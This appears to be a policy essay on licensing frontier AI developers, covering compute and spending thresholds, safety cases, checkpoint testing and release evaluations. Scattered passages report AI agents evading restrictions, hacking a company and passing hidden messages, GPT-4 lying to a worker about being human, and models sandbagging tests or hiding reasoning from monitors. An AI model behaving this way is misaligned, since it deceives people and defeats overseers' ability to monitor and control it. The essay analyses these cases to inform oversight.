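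A licence for a training run covers one planned computation. Officials would review the project before it started, when they could still require monitoring and isolation. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies also spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long run. If a licence were required only above a high compute threshold, it would not cover those experiments, even if one of them led to the most important discovery.

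A model licence covers a particular system, so officials can test that system directly, as drug regulators do. Testing it only after training is too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's. Developers also keep changing their models after release, so the law has to specify how much change counts as a new model.

A hardware licence covers making, selling, owning or renting large numbers of advanced chips. Every frontier developer needs these chips, few companies can make them, and the United States already requires licences to export the most powerful ones to China. Sales records would help officials find undeclared training runs. However, the same chips also run weather models and customer-service chatbots, and a licence to own them would not show that the owner uses them carefully.

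### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. It does not specifically call for licensing, and its approach would work with light or strict rules.

Their main argument is that some of the worst risks do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Or it might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also come from combining models that officials might approve if they examined each one separately. For example, a developer could have a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge.

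Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, which works because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's procedures fail, so the law regulates many financial firms as institutions. A model that runs on its developer's servers is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and how the developer responds to new attacks.

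The comparison works less well for models with published weights. The developer cannot control the copies, so publishing the weights is more like shipping a drug, and a separate check on the model makes sense at that point. For other work, the case for licensing companies is strong. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened partly because two teams at OpenAI did not share what they knew, and officials who looked only at the model would probably have missed this.

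### How to count operations

Most proposals use training compute to decide which work is large enough to regulate. Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for estimating it is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

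For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, C is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26. This exceeds the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill, and the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 and the state laws. N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small part of the total. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, C would be 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds only the lower threshold.

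A regulator can check the answer against the hardware. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would take just under four months (10^7 seconds) to do 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If a company's electricity bills showed eight months of training on those chips, officials would have good reason to ask what else it had trained.

The same arithmetic gives a threshold for sites. The time a data centre needs is the number of operations divided by its speed:

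| Useful operations per second | Chips, at 4 × 10^14 each | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 250 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10^18 | 2,500 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^19 | 25,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10^20 | 250,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

A data centre running continuously at 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to reach 10^25 operations. The model would be obsolete before it was finished, so a regulator could reasonably exempt sites of that size. If few runs last longer than four months, a rule for sites should start at around 10^18 operations a second to catch runs of 10^25 operations, and at around 10^19 to catch runs of 10^26.

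### How many models exceed each threshold

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The total must be considerably higher now. Epoch's count is uncertain because developers often keep training details secret, and Epoch then has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. The count may also miss models that companies use only in-house.

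Far fewer models exceed 10^26 operations. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

A licensing office could manage these numbers today, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that this meant systems more advanced than any that then existed. Grok 3 passed the threshold less than sixteen months after the order, by which time President Trump had revoked it. Epoch finds that the compute used for frontier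 models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months.

### Where compute thresholds fail

Developers keep learning to train equally good models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the lower threshold, yet the model matched leading American ones on many standard tests. A model can also use more compute without being much better. Transformer reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

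A small model can also learn from a stronger one. The developer has the stronger model answer a large number of questions, then trains the small model to imitate the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A law that counts only the small model's training would let a developer pass on much of a large model's ability without coming near the threshold. Counting the large model's training as well would put thousands of hobbyists' models over it.

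Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after it is trained. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train, though it could beat many frontier models at coding. A company could also run dozens of small models as a team. None would need a licence, even if the team could do more harm than one large model.

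Other runs are large but mostly harmless. Epoch's search for models above 10^25 operations includes video generators, which are unlikely to help anyone design a virus. A company can also use 10^26 operations on a run that fails. A compute threshold should therefore apply only to general-purpose models, as it does in the state laws, and officials should be able to release a developer from the heavier duties once tests show that its model is weak.

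Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count the same stretch of training twice if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training might never end. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the count by switching to a different type of arithmetic. A regulator could settle most of these questions with detailed guidance, but it would have to revise the guidance often, and companies would have a strong incentive to look for gaps.

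Yet even Ball and Ramakrishnan say nobody has found a better proxy among the properties of models. Officials can use a threshold to choose which projects to look at first, but it is too crude to determine by itself whether a project is dangerous.

### Spending, revenue and tested capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending test exempts small companies and counts the cost of experiments, which a limit on single training runs leaves out. Because planned spending counts, the test also covers a new company before it has spent the money.

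They expect a spending trigger to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. This may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is about $1 billion every nine days, although part of it pays for serving customers. Epoch estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year, only slightly slower than training compute. If smaller companies follow, a $1 billion trigger could soon cover many that are far behind the frontier.

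A spending threshold also misses developers who can train capable models for little money. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3 at under $6 million, not counting earlier research. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A law that requires both covers fewer harmless projects but also misses more of the dangerous ones.

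Revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. The state laws use it to decide which developers have the heavier duties, and it is a fair guide to who can afford them. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded developer could train a very powerful model before earning any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

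Tested capability is closest to what the public cares about. But, as with the Center for AI Policy's tiers, test results come too late to decide who may start training, and researchers still disagree about how to measure traits such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same tests of every developer above a certain level of compute or spending, and using the results only to decide how strict the conditions should be.

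Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for AI safety and moving to specific rules as regulators learn more. This is sensible for the conditions of a licence, but the rule on who needs one should be specific from the start, because a developer that could be prosecuted for training without a licence has to be able to work out in advance whether it needs one. The best arrangement is probably a company licence, required for either a large training run or very high spending on general-purpose AI.

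### A university with an open-weight model

Suppose the developer of the model in the first calculation has published its weights, and a university fine-tunes the model on 10^8 tokens of medical notes. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^20 operations, which is 1/200,000 of the original run. The university needs a licence only if the law counts the operations in the original run as well as its own.

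California's law depends on how much compute the developer itself used, so the university would be exempt. The European Commission's guidelines have a similar effect. They generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. S. 2938 is less clear, because it applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce.

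Exempting the university is right for most research, but fine-tuning on this scale is also enough to remove a model's safeguards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, so the university could be working with a model close to the frontier. A licence requirement for every university that fine-tunes such a model would be very hard to enforce. Requiring the original developer to get permission before publishing the weights would be more effective.

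### A start-up just under the threshold

A start-up that wanted to avoid a licence could train the same model on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens instead of 2 × 10^13. Training would then take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, and the model would probably be only slightly worse.

Whether this worked would depend on whether the law counted the later stages of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that these stages took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total compute. If the law counted them, as the state laws do, even 10 per cent would raise the start-up's total to about 1.07 × 10^26, and it would need a licence.

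A second, lower threshold would make avoidance less attractive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes that governments regulate developers above a lower threshold and prohibit anyone from exceeding a higher one. A domestic law could similarly require notice at 10^25 and a licence at 10^26. The start-up would then have to tell officials about its plans, and they could ask why the run stopped where it did.

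### A run split across sites

A law that counts all the compute in a training run covers a developer that spreads the run over several data centres. But the developer could also divide the work among companies or over time. Three subsidiaries might each train the same model for a month, passing the weights from one to the next, and each could say it had used only a third of the compute.

An AI law could add together all the compute that related companies put into one set of weights, and punish anyone who divided a run to stay below the threshold. There is a precedent in American banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. The AI rule would be harder to apply across borders, because a foreign partner might refuse to hand over its records.

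### A model that helps to build its successor

Using models to develop better models is already routine. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. A licence requirement for "self-improving AI" could therefore cover nearly everything a frontier laboratory does.

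Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it should count if a coding agent improves the software used for training, or if an agent runs experiments and picks the best results. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and the company uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. If the law covers only models above the threshold, it does not cover the successor, which may be more capable. If the law also covers every model developed with help from a covered one, officials have to judge how much the covered model contributed to each discovery.

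A company licence avoids most of this argument, because the company needs permission for its frontier work whether people or AI models do the research. For the riskiest part, using an internal model to develop the next one, officials could require the laboratory to evaluate the model first. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, finds this requirement practical in principle but doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. An inspector could at least check which models have access to the training systems, which is much easier than deciding whether a model has improved itself.

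### Would the superintelligence bill ban today's models?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids the weaknesses of compute thresholds by also banning systems of any size that have any of its six precursor traits. Reason thinks this would cover systems already in use, and objects to outlawing AI for what it could do rather than for harm it has done.

The bill's wording, as Reason quotes it, largely supports the objection. A trait counts if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Lawyers could argue about what "greatly" means, but, as Reason points out, "automate" is unqualified.

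A court might decide that a system automates research only if it does the whole job without people. That reading would exempt current models, but the sponsors' press release undermines it by describing today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Even if the court accepted it, a model would still have to lack the other five traits to be exempt. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions and hacked into Hugging Face in July. Models could already deceive humans in 2023, when GPT-4, during a test, told a worker it was trying to hire online that it had a vision impairment, to hide that it was a machine.

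A defendant could reply that a trait counts only when it is strong enough to lead to superintelligence. This might protect GPT-4, but it would hardly protect the models that companies now use to build their successors. Roll Call reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The bill probably would not pause a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, but his statement does not answer the objection about general-purpose models.

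Some supporters might accept losing useful current models to avoid a catastrophe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. But the bill also creates a charter so that companies can resume advanced work after the pause. If nearly every advanced model has a forbidden trait, a chartered company could not lawfully build one unless the bill made an exception.

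The sponsors could fix this by attaching a test and a minimum score to each trait. For research, the test might be whether a model can complete a defined project without human help. A model that reached the minimum score would require the department's permission, and the outright ban would apply only to superintelligence.

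## Standards for training

The company that plans to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March 2027 would need a licence whether the threshold was 10^25 or 10^26. Two proposals describe what it would then have to do. *Certified Safe* (2024) designs a full system of staged approval, run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The system takes most of its steps from the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft, and it resembles the two-permit procedure for reactors. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes how a country could gradually build up to requiring approval.

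Under Belfield's proposal, companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. *Certified Safe* suggests that a country could instead start by requiring approval before release, and also require it before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield's order seems better, because a check before release would not prevent accidents like OpenAI's.

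### The application

Under *Certified Safe*, a company would first report how much compute it planned to use for a training run. A board of officials and independent experts would review any run above 10^26 operations. The board could also choose to review a slightly smaller run, or one with an unusual design, so a start-up that stopped at 9.6 × 10^25 operations could not count on avoiding review.

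The company would then apply for a training authorisation, describing the model's design, training data and intended uses. Officials might ask, for example, whether the data included laboratory methods for growing dangerous viruses, and whether the company could leave them out.

The application would also contain a timeline. With 90,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, the run would take about 96 days. The company might plan 2.4 × 10^26 operations (77 days) for the main stage and 6 × 10^25 (19 days) for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would also predict how well the model would do on particular tests at set points in the run, with a range for each prediction.

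These predictions would determine the precautions. A company that expected a model to be good at hacking would need stronger isolation and more secure data centres than one that expected a modest improvement. *Certified Safe* also asks for a safety buffer, so that the precautions would still be adequate if the model were somewhat more capable than predicted.

The board could inspect the sites and ask for any relevant information. If it could not confirm that the predictions were reasonable, it would probably refuse the application. Otherwise, it would issue an authorisation that specified the data centres, the schedule and the amount of compute. The company could not double the size of the run or move it to another site without applying again.

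Belfield argues that this would add little to a company's burden, because companies already plan such runs carefully and assess their risks. That is fair for the paperwork, but waiting for approval could be expensive. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, 90,000 of them would cost $4.3 million a day, so a month's delay with the chips idle would cost about $130 million. The company could use some of the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Still, a regulator would need a deadline for its decisions, and companies would need to apply well before their chips were ready.

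### The safety case

Belfield suggests that the risk assessment could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training run is acceptably safe. The safety case would cover the expected capabilities and risks, the protection of information, and the plans for testing. Nuclear operators already write safety cases to build and run their plants.

A safety case starts with a claim that is narrow enough to check, such as "training and testing this model at these two sites will not cause a catastrophe". The writer divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. For the March run, the main claims might be these:

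| Claim | Evidence available before training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model will be unable to do serious damage | Predictions based on smaller models | Nobody can test the model yet |
| It will be unable to get out of the test systems | Attempts by human hackers and earlier models to escape | The new model may be a better hacker |
| Staff will notice trouble and stop the run in time | Drills, and records of how quickly monitors raised past alarms | The new model may hide its reasoning |
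| Nobody will steal the weights | Security inspections and simulated thefts | A foreign state may try harder than the testers |

The first claim would be enough by itself if the company could prove it, but it is the hardest to prove because companies train frontier models to do things earlier models could not. A company might also want to argue that the model will be well behaved. It would have almost no evidence for this before training, since the model acquires its behaviour during the run.

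The case therefore has to rest mostly on containment and monitoring, which exist before the model does. A sensible applicant would claim only that its controls were adequate for a model up to a stated level of ability, and would promise to stop if tests showed that the model had passed that level. Instead of relying on the company's forecast, the board would have to believe that the tests would reveal a more capable model in time. That is still hard to establish if the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

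### How well companies can forecast capabilities

Forecasting a model's abilities takes two steps. The first, much easier step is to predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Developers can do this by training a series of small models and extending the trend. OpenAI did so for GPT-4 using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

The second step is to predict particular skills from loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) write that loss extrapolates remarkably well but is "only weakly tied to the capabilities we care about". Two models with almost the same loss may perform very differently on a task. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho pooled existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable trends in only 39 per cent of cases. Such a forecast might still be useful for a hacking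 test with hundreds of graded tasks, where skill often rises gradually, but it would be much less useful for a trait such as deceiving the developer.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between loss and capability, because it adds skills after the company has measured the loss. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress would come from larger runs of pretraining, the main stage of training before feedback, when companies were already turning to other methods.

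Trends can also change suddenly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the old trend from that month would have predicted only about 53 per cent of the gain that followed. Epoch also found that progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. A company that knows its own training recipe should forecast its next model more accurately than these industry-wide trends would, but it is also the most likely to be trying a new recipe, which could change the trend again.

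Forecasts are probably good enough to help a regulator choose precautions and decide when to test, but they are not reliable enough to justify refusing a training run or letting it continue without checks.

### Checks during the run

During training, a company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run continues. If the March run had ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the company would save one every 3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly every ten days. *Certified Safe* recommends running quick tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often. Because an unfinished model follows instructions badly, testers would give each copy a little extra training before testing it, to bring out what it can do.

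Suppose the company predicted that the model would solve 15 to 25 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at the fourth checkpoint, but the model solved 30 per cent. The company would have to revise its predictions for later checkpoints. If the new predictions were much higher, it would also have to strengthen its security and safety measures. The board could pause the run if the new predictions would probably have led it to refuse the original application.

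This gives companies a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating would mean paying for precautions they did not need, and underestimating would risk a pause. But a company could avoid both by forecasting a very wide range, which *Certified Safe* would sometimes allow for novel models. A regulator could discourage this by basing the precautions on the top of the range.

*Certified Safe* would also let the board pause training if a model matched the best existing models after only a third of the run and the company expected it to improve substantially. This might be quite ordinary, because a run that uses five times as much compute as the last one, about a year's growth at the frontier, has already used 1.7 times the old total a third of the way through. The gap between the results and the forecast is a better reason to stop.

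Some grounds for stopping a training run are unrelated to test scores. Inspectors would check that the safeguards were running and that the company was training the model it had described. Belfield proposes that governments halt runs that break the rules, including undeclared ones. One way to find undeclared runs is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for secret training. The check does not show the auditor the content of the work.

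Because a regulator would often learn of trouble too late, the licence should require the company itself to stop a training run when certain events occur, such as agents sending messages through an unapproved channel or reaching the internet from an isolated system. The company would then need the regulator's agreement to restart. If this rule had applied to OpenAI in May, the company would have had to stop the run when its team noticed the hidden messages.

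While the run continued, the company and the regulator would also agree on the tests for the finished model.

### Permission to use the model for research

A regulator could allow a company to train a model without allowing it to use that model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal law to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". These limits would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters.

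For a company that finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 per cent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between a third and a half. The company could continue its research with the previous model during the wait. The wait would be useful mainly if somebody tested the new model during it and could extend it when the results were bad, because a fixed wait with no power to refuse approval would only postpone the risk.

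The company's waiting period is difficult to define. If the period starts when training ends, the company could use a late checkpoint for research before then. It could also train a smaller model on the new model's answers and use that instead. "Capabilities research" has no clearer boundary than "self-improving AI". Safety researchers need early access to find the model's faults, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

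A workable rule would probably restrict what the new model can access rather than what it is used for. The permission could list the computers and code open to the model, its checkpoints and any model trained on its answers, and inspectors could compare that list with the access logs. Safety testers could work with the model on separate machines from the first day, while the company's main training code stayed closed to it. Some safety work would suffer, and a researcher could still copy the model's suggestions by hand, but large teams of agents could not do the company's research unnoticed.

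A regulator could also limit how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures would be helpful in reports but are hard to turn into limits. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could see what the company withheld, but would still have to interpret it.

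### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and adds that no incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

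This is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise, because the company is giving up time while its competitors continue. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when its precautions are good enough. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate".

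Amodei had already called for binding regulation in June. Besides the speed limit, the November essay asks for laws on risk assessment, testing, audits, independent evaluators working within the companies, and the pace of frontier development.

### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

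Perplexity is another way to express loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure its loss, testers run it on a text of n tokens that it has not seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pn, then

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

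Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests and current alignment checks to become less reliable. One milestone for crossing the first limit might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

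Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from more efficient training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. Perplexity would also suit a licence, because a company can forecast it before a training run and measure it at every checkpoint.

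Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports these drawbacks in detail in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

Kaplan first objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

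The second is that companies could cheat very easily, by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments, or practice tasks, for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

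Davidmanheim (2026) also points out, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. The second company would have passed Pachocki's window and the first would not have reached it, though their models were equally good. A regulator could fix this by choosing the text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the text.

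The objection about reinforcement learning is much harder to answer, and OpenAI's own models are evidence for it. But Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they seem. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### What a licence could enforce

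A condition is enforceable only if the company can know before it acts what it must do, and an inspector can check whether the company did it. The voluntary steps differ a good deal in how well they meet these two requirements.

| Voluntary step | Could it be a licence condition? | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a run to improve security and alignment | Yes, if the licence lists the improvements | Whether each one is working before training starts |
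| Waiting before using a new model for research | Yes, if the rule covers checkpoints and models trained on its answers | Access logs for training code and research computers |
| Staying within a perplexity limit | As a trigger for review, but not as the only limit | Loss per character on a text the regulator has kept secret |
| Not crossing a limit until monitoring improves | Only after somebody defines the improvement | For example, how many planted cases of misconduct the monitors catch |
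| Moving researchers to safety work | Hardly, because job titles are easy to change | Staff and compute records, as background |

A licence should name the required precautions and let training start as soon as they work. A compulsory six-week delay before every run would be the easiest condition to enforce, but it would treat a company that had fixed its security the same as one that had done nothing. Alignment is harder to write into a licence than security because there is no agreed test for it. The regulator could start with the causes of misalignment that companies have already found, by requiring companies to review their reinforcement learning environments before use and letting inspectors examine a random sample. Inspectors would miss many faults, since a single company may have thousands of environments, but a company that expected a sample check would have a reason to look for faults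 first.

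## Standards for evaluation before release

The March run would end in June 2027 with a finished model that the company wanted to sell. Under a release licence, the authority would have to decide whether outsiders could use the model and on what terms. Existing tests mostly help developers improve their models, and nobody designed them to support a refusal that a company could contest in court.

### What the tests measure

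The tests would cover the dangers that most proposals single out: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

For a capability evaluation, testers switch off the model's filters to see the most it can do. For biological weapons, they might give a laboratory task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. The task has to use a harmless organism, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the results would hold for a dangerous one. Hacking is easier to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

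Safeguard tests are run on a model with its filters on. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security start-up Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt will get forbidden help from a model. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 2.9 per cent chance, 24 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The attacker would then have an answer from the model, which is still a long way from a working weapon.

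To assess the risk of loss of control, testers also need to know whether a model will misbehave of its own accord when it has the chance. AISI describes alignment evaluations, which test for this, as nascent and considers the problem significantly harder than measuring capability.

A licensing authority could pass a model on weapons risk if it could not give serious help with a weapon even with its safeguards off. If it could, the authority would refuse a licence unless the company showed that its safeguards were adequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes roughly this but does not define adequate safeguards. The authority would have to set a numerical limit, such as the proportion of attacks by skilled testers that may succeed.

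Safeguards should count for much less if the company wants to publish the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but fine-tuning might undo it.

### Who runs the tests

The company that develops a model knows it best but has an interest in a good result. Government testers have less experience with frontier models but know more about weapons, and much of that knowledge is classified. S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Congress, would offer classified testing and, where feasible, third-party assessments and blind evaluations, in which the testers would presumably not know whose model they were testing.

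Classified knowledge is hard for testers to use. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) points out that testers would need security clearances and other agencies would need a way to send them data. Khan finds that these arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

Testers also need more access than a customer has. With only the public product, they can test the safeguards but may badly underestimate what the model can do without them. They need a version with the filters off and, if the company plans to publish the weights, permission to fine-tune it. They should also see the model's full written reasoning, which companies often only summarise for customers. This reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, but without it testers often can't tell whether the model did not take an action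 because it was wrong or because the model could not find a way to do it.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the authority would license an agent only if it caused a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

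(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure in those 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down.

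Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks might be too high, because an agent that did a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

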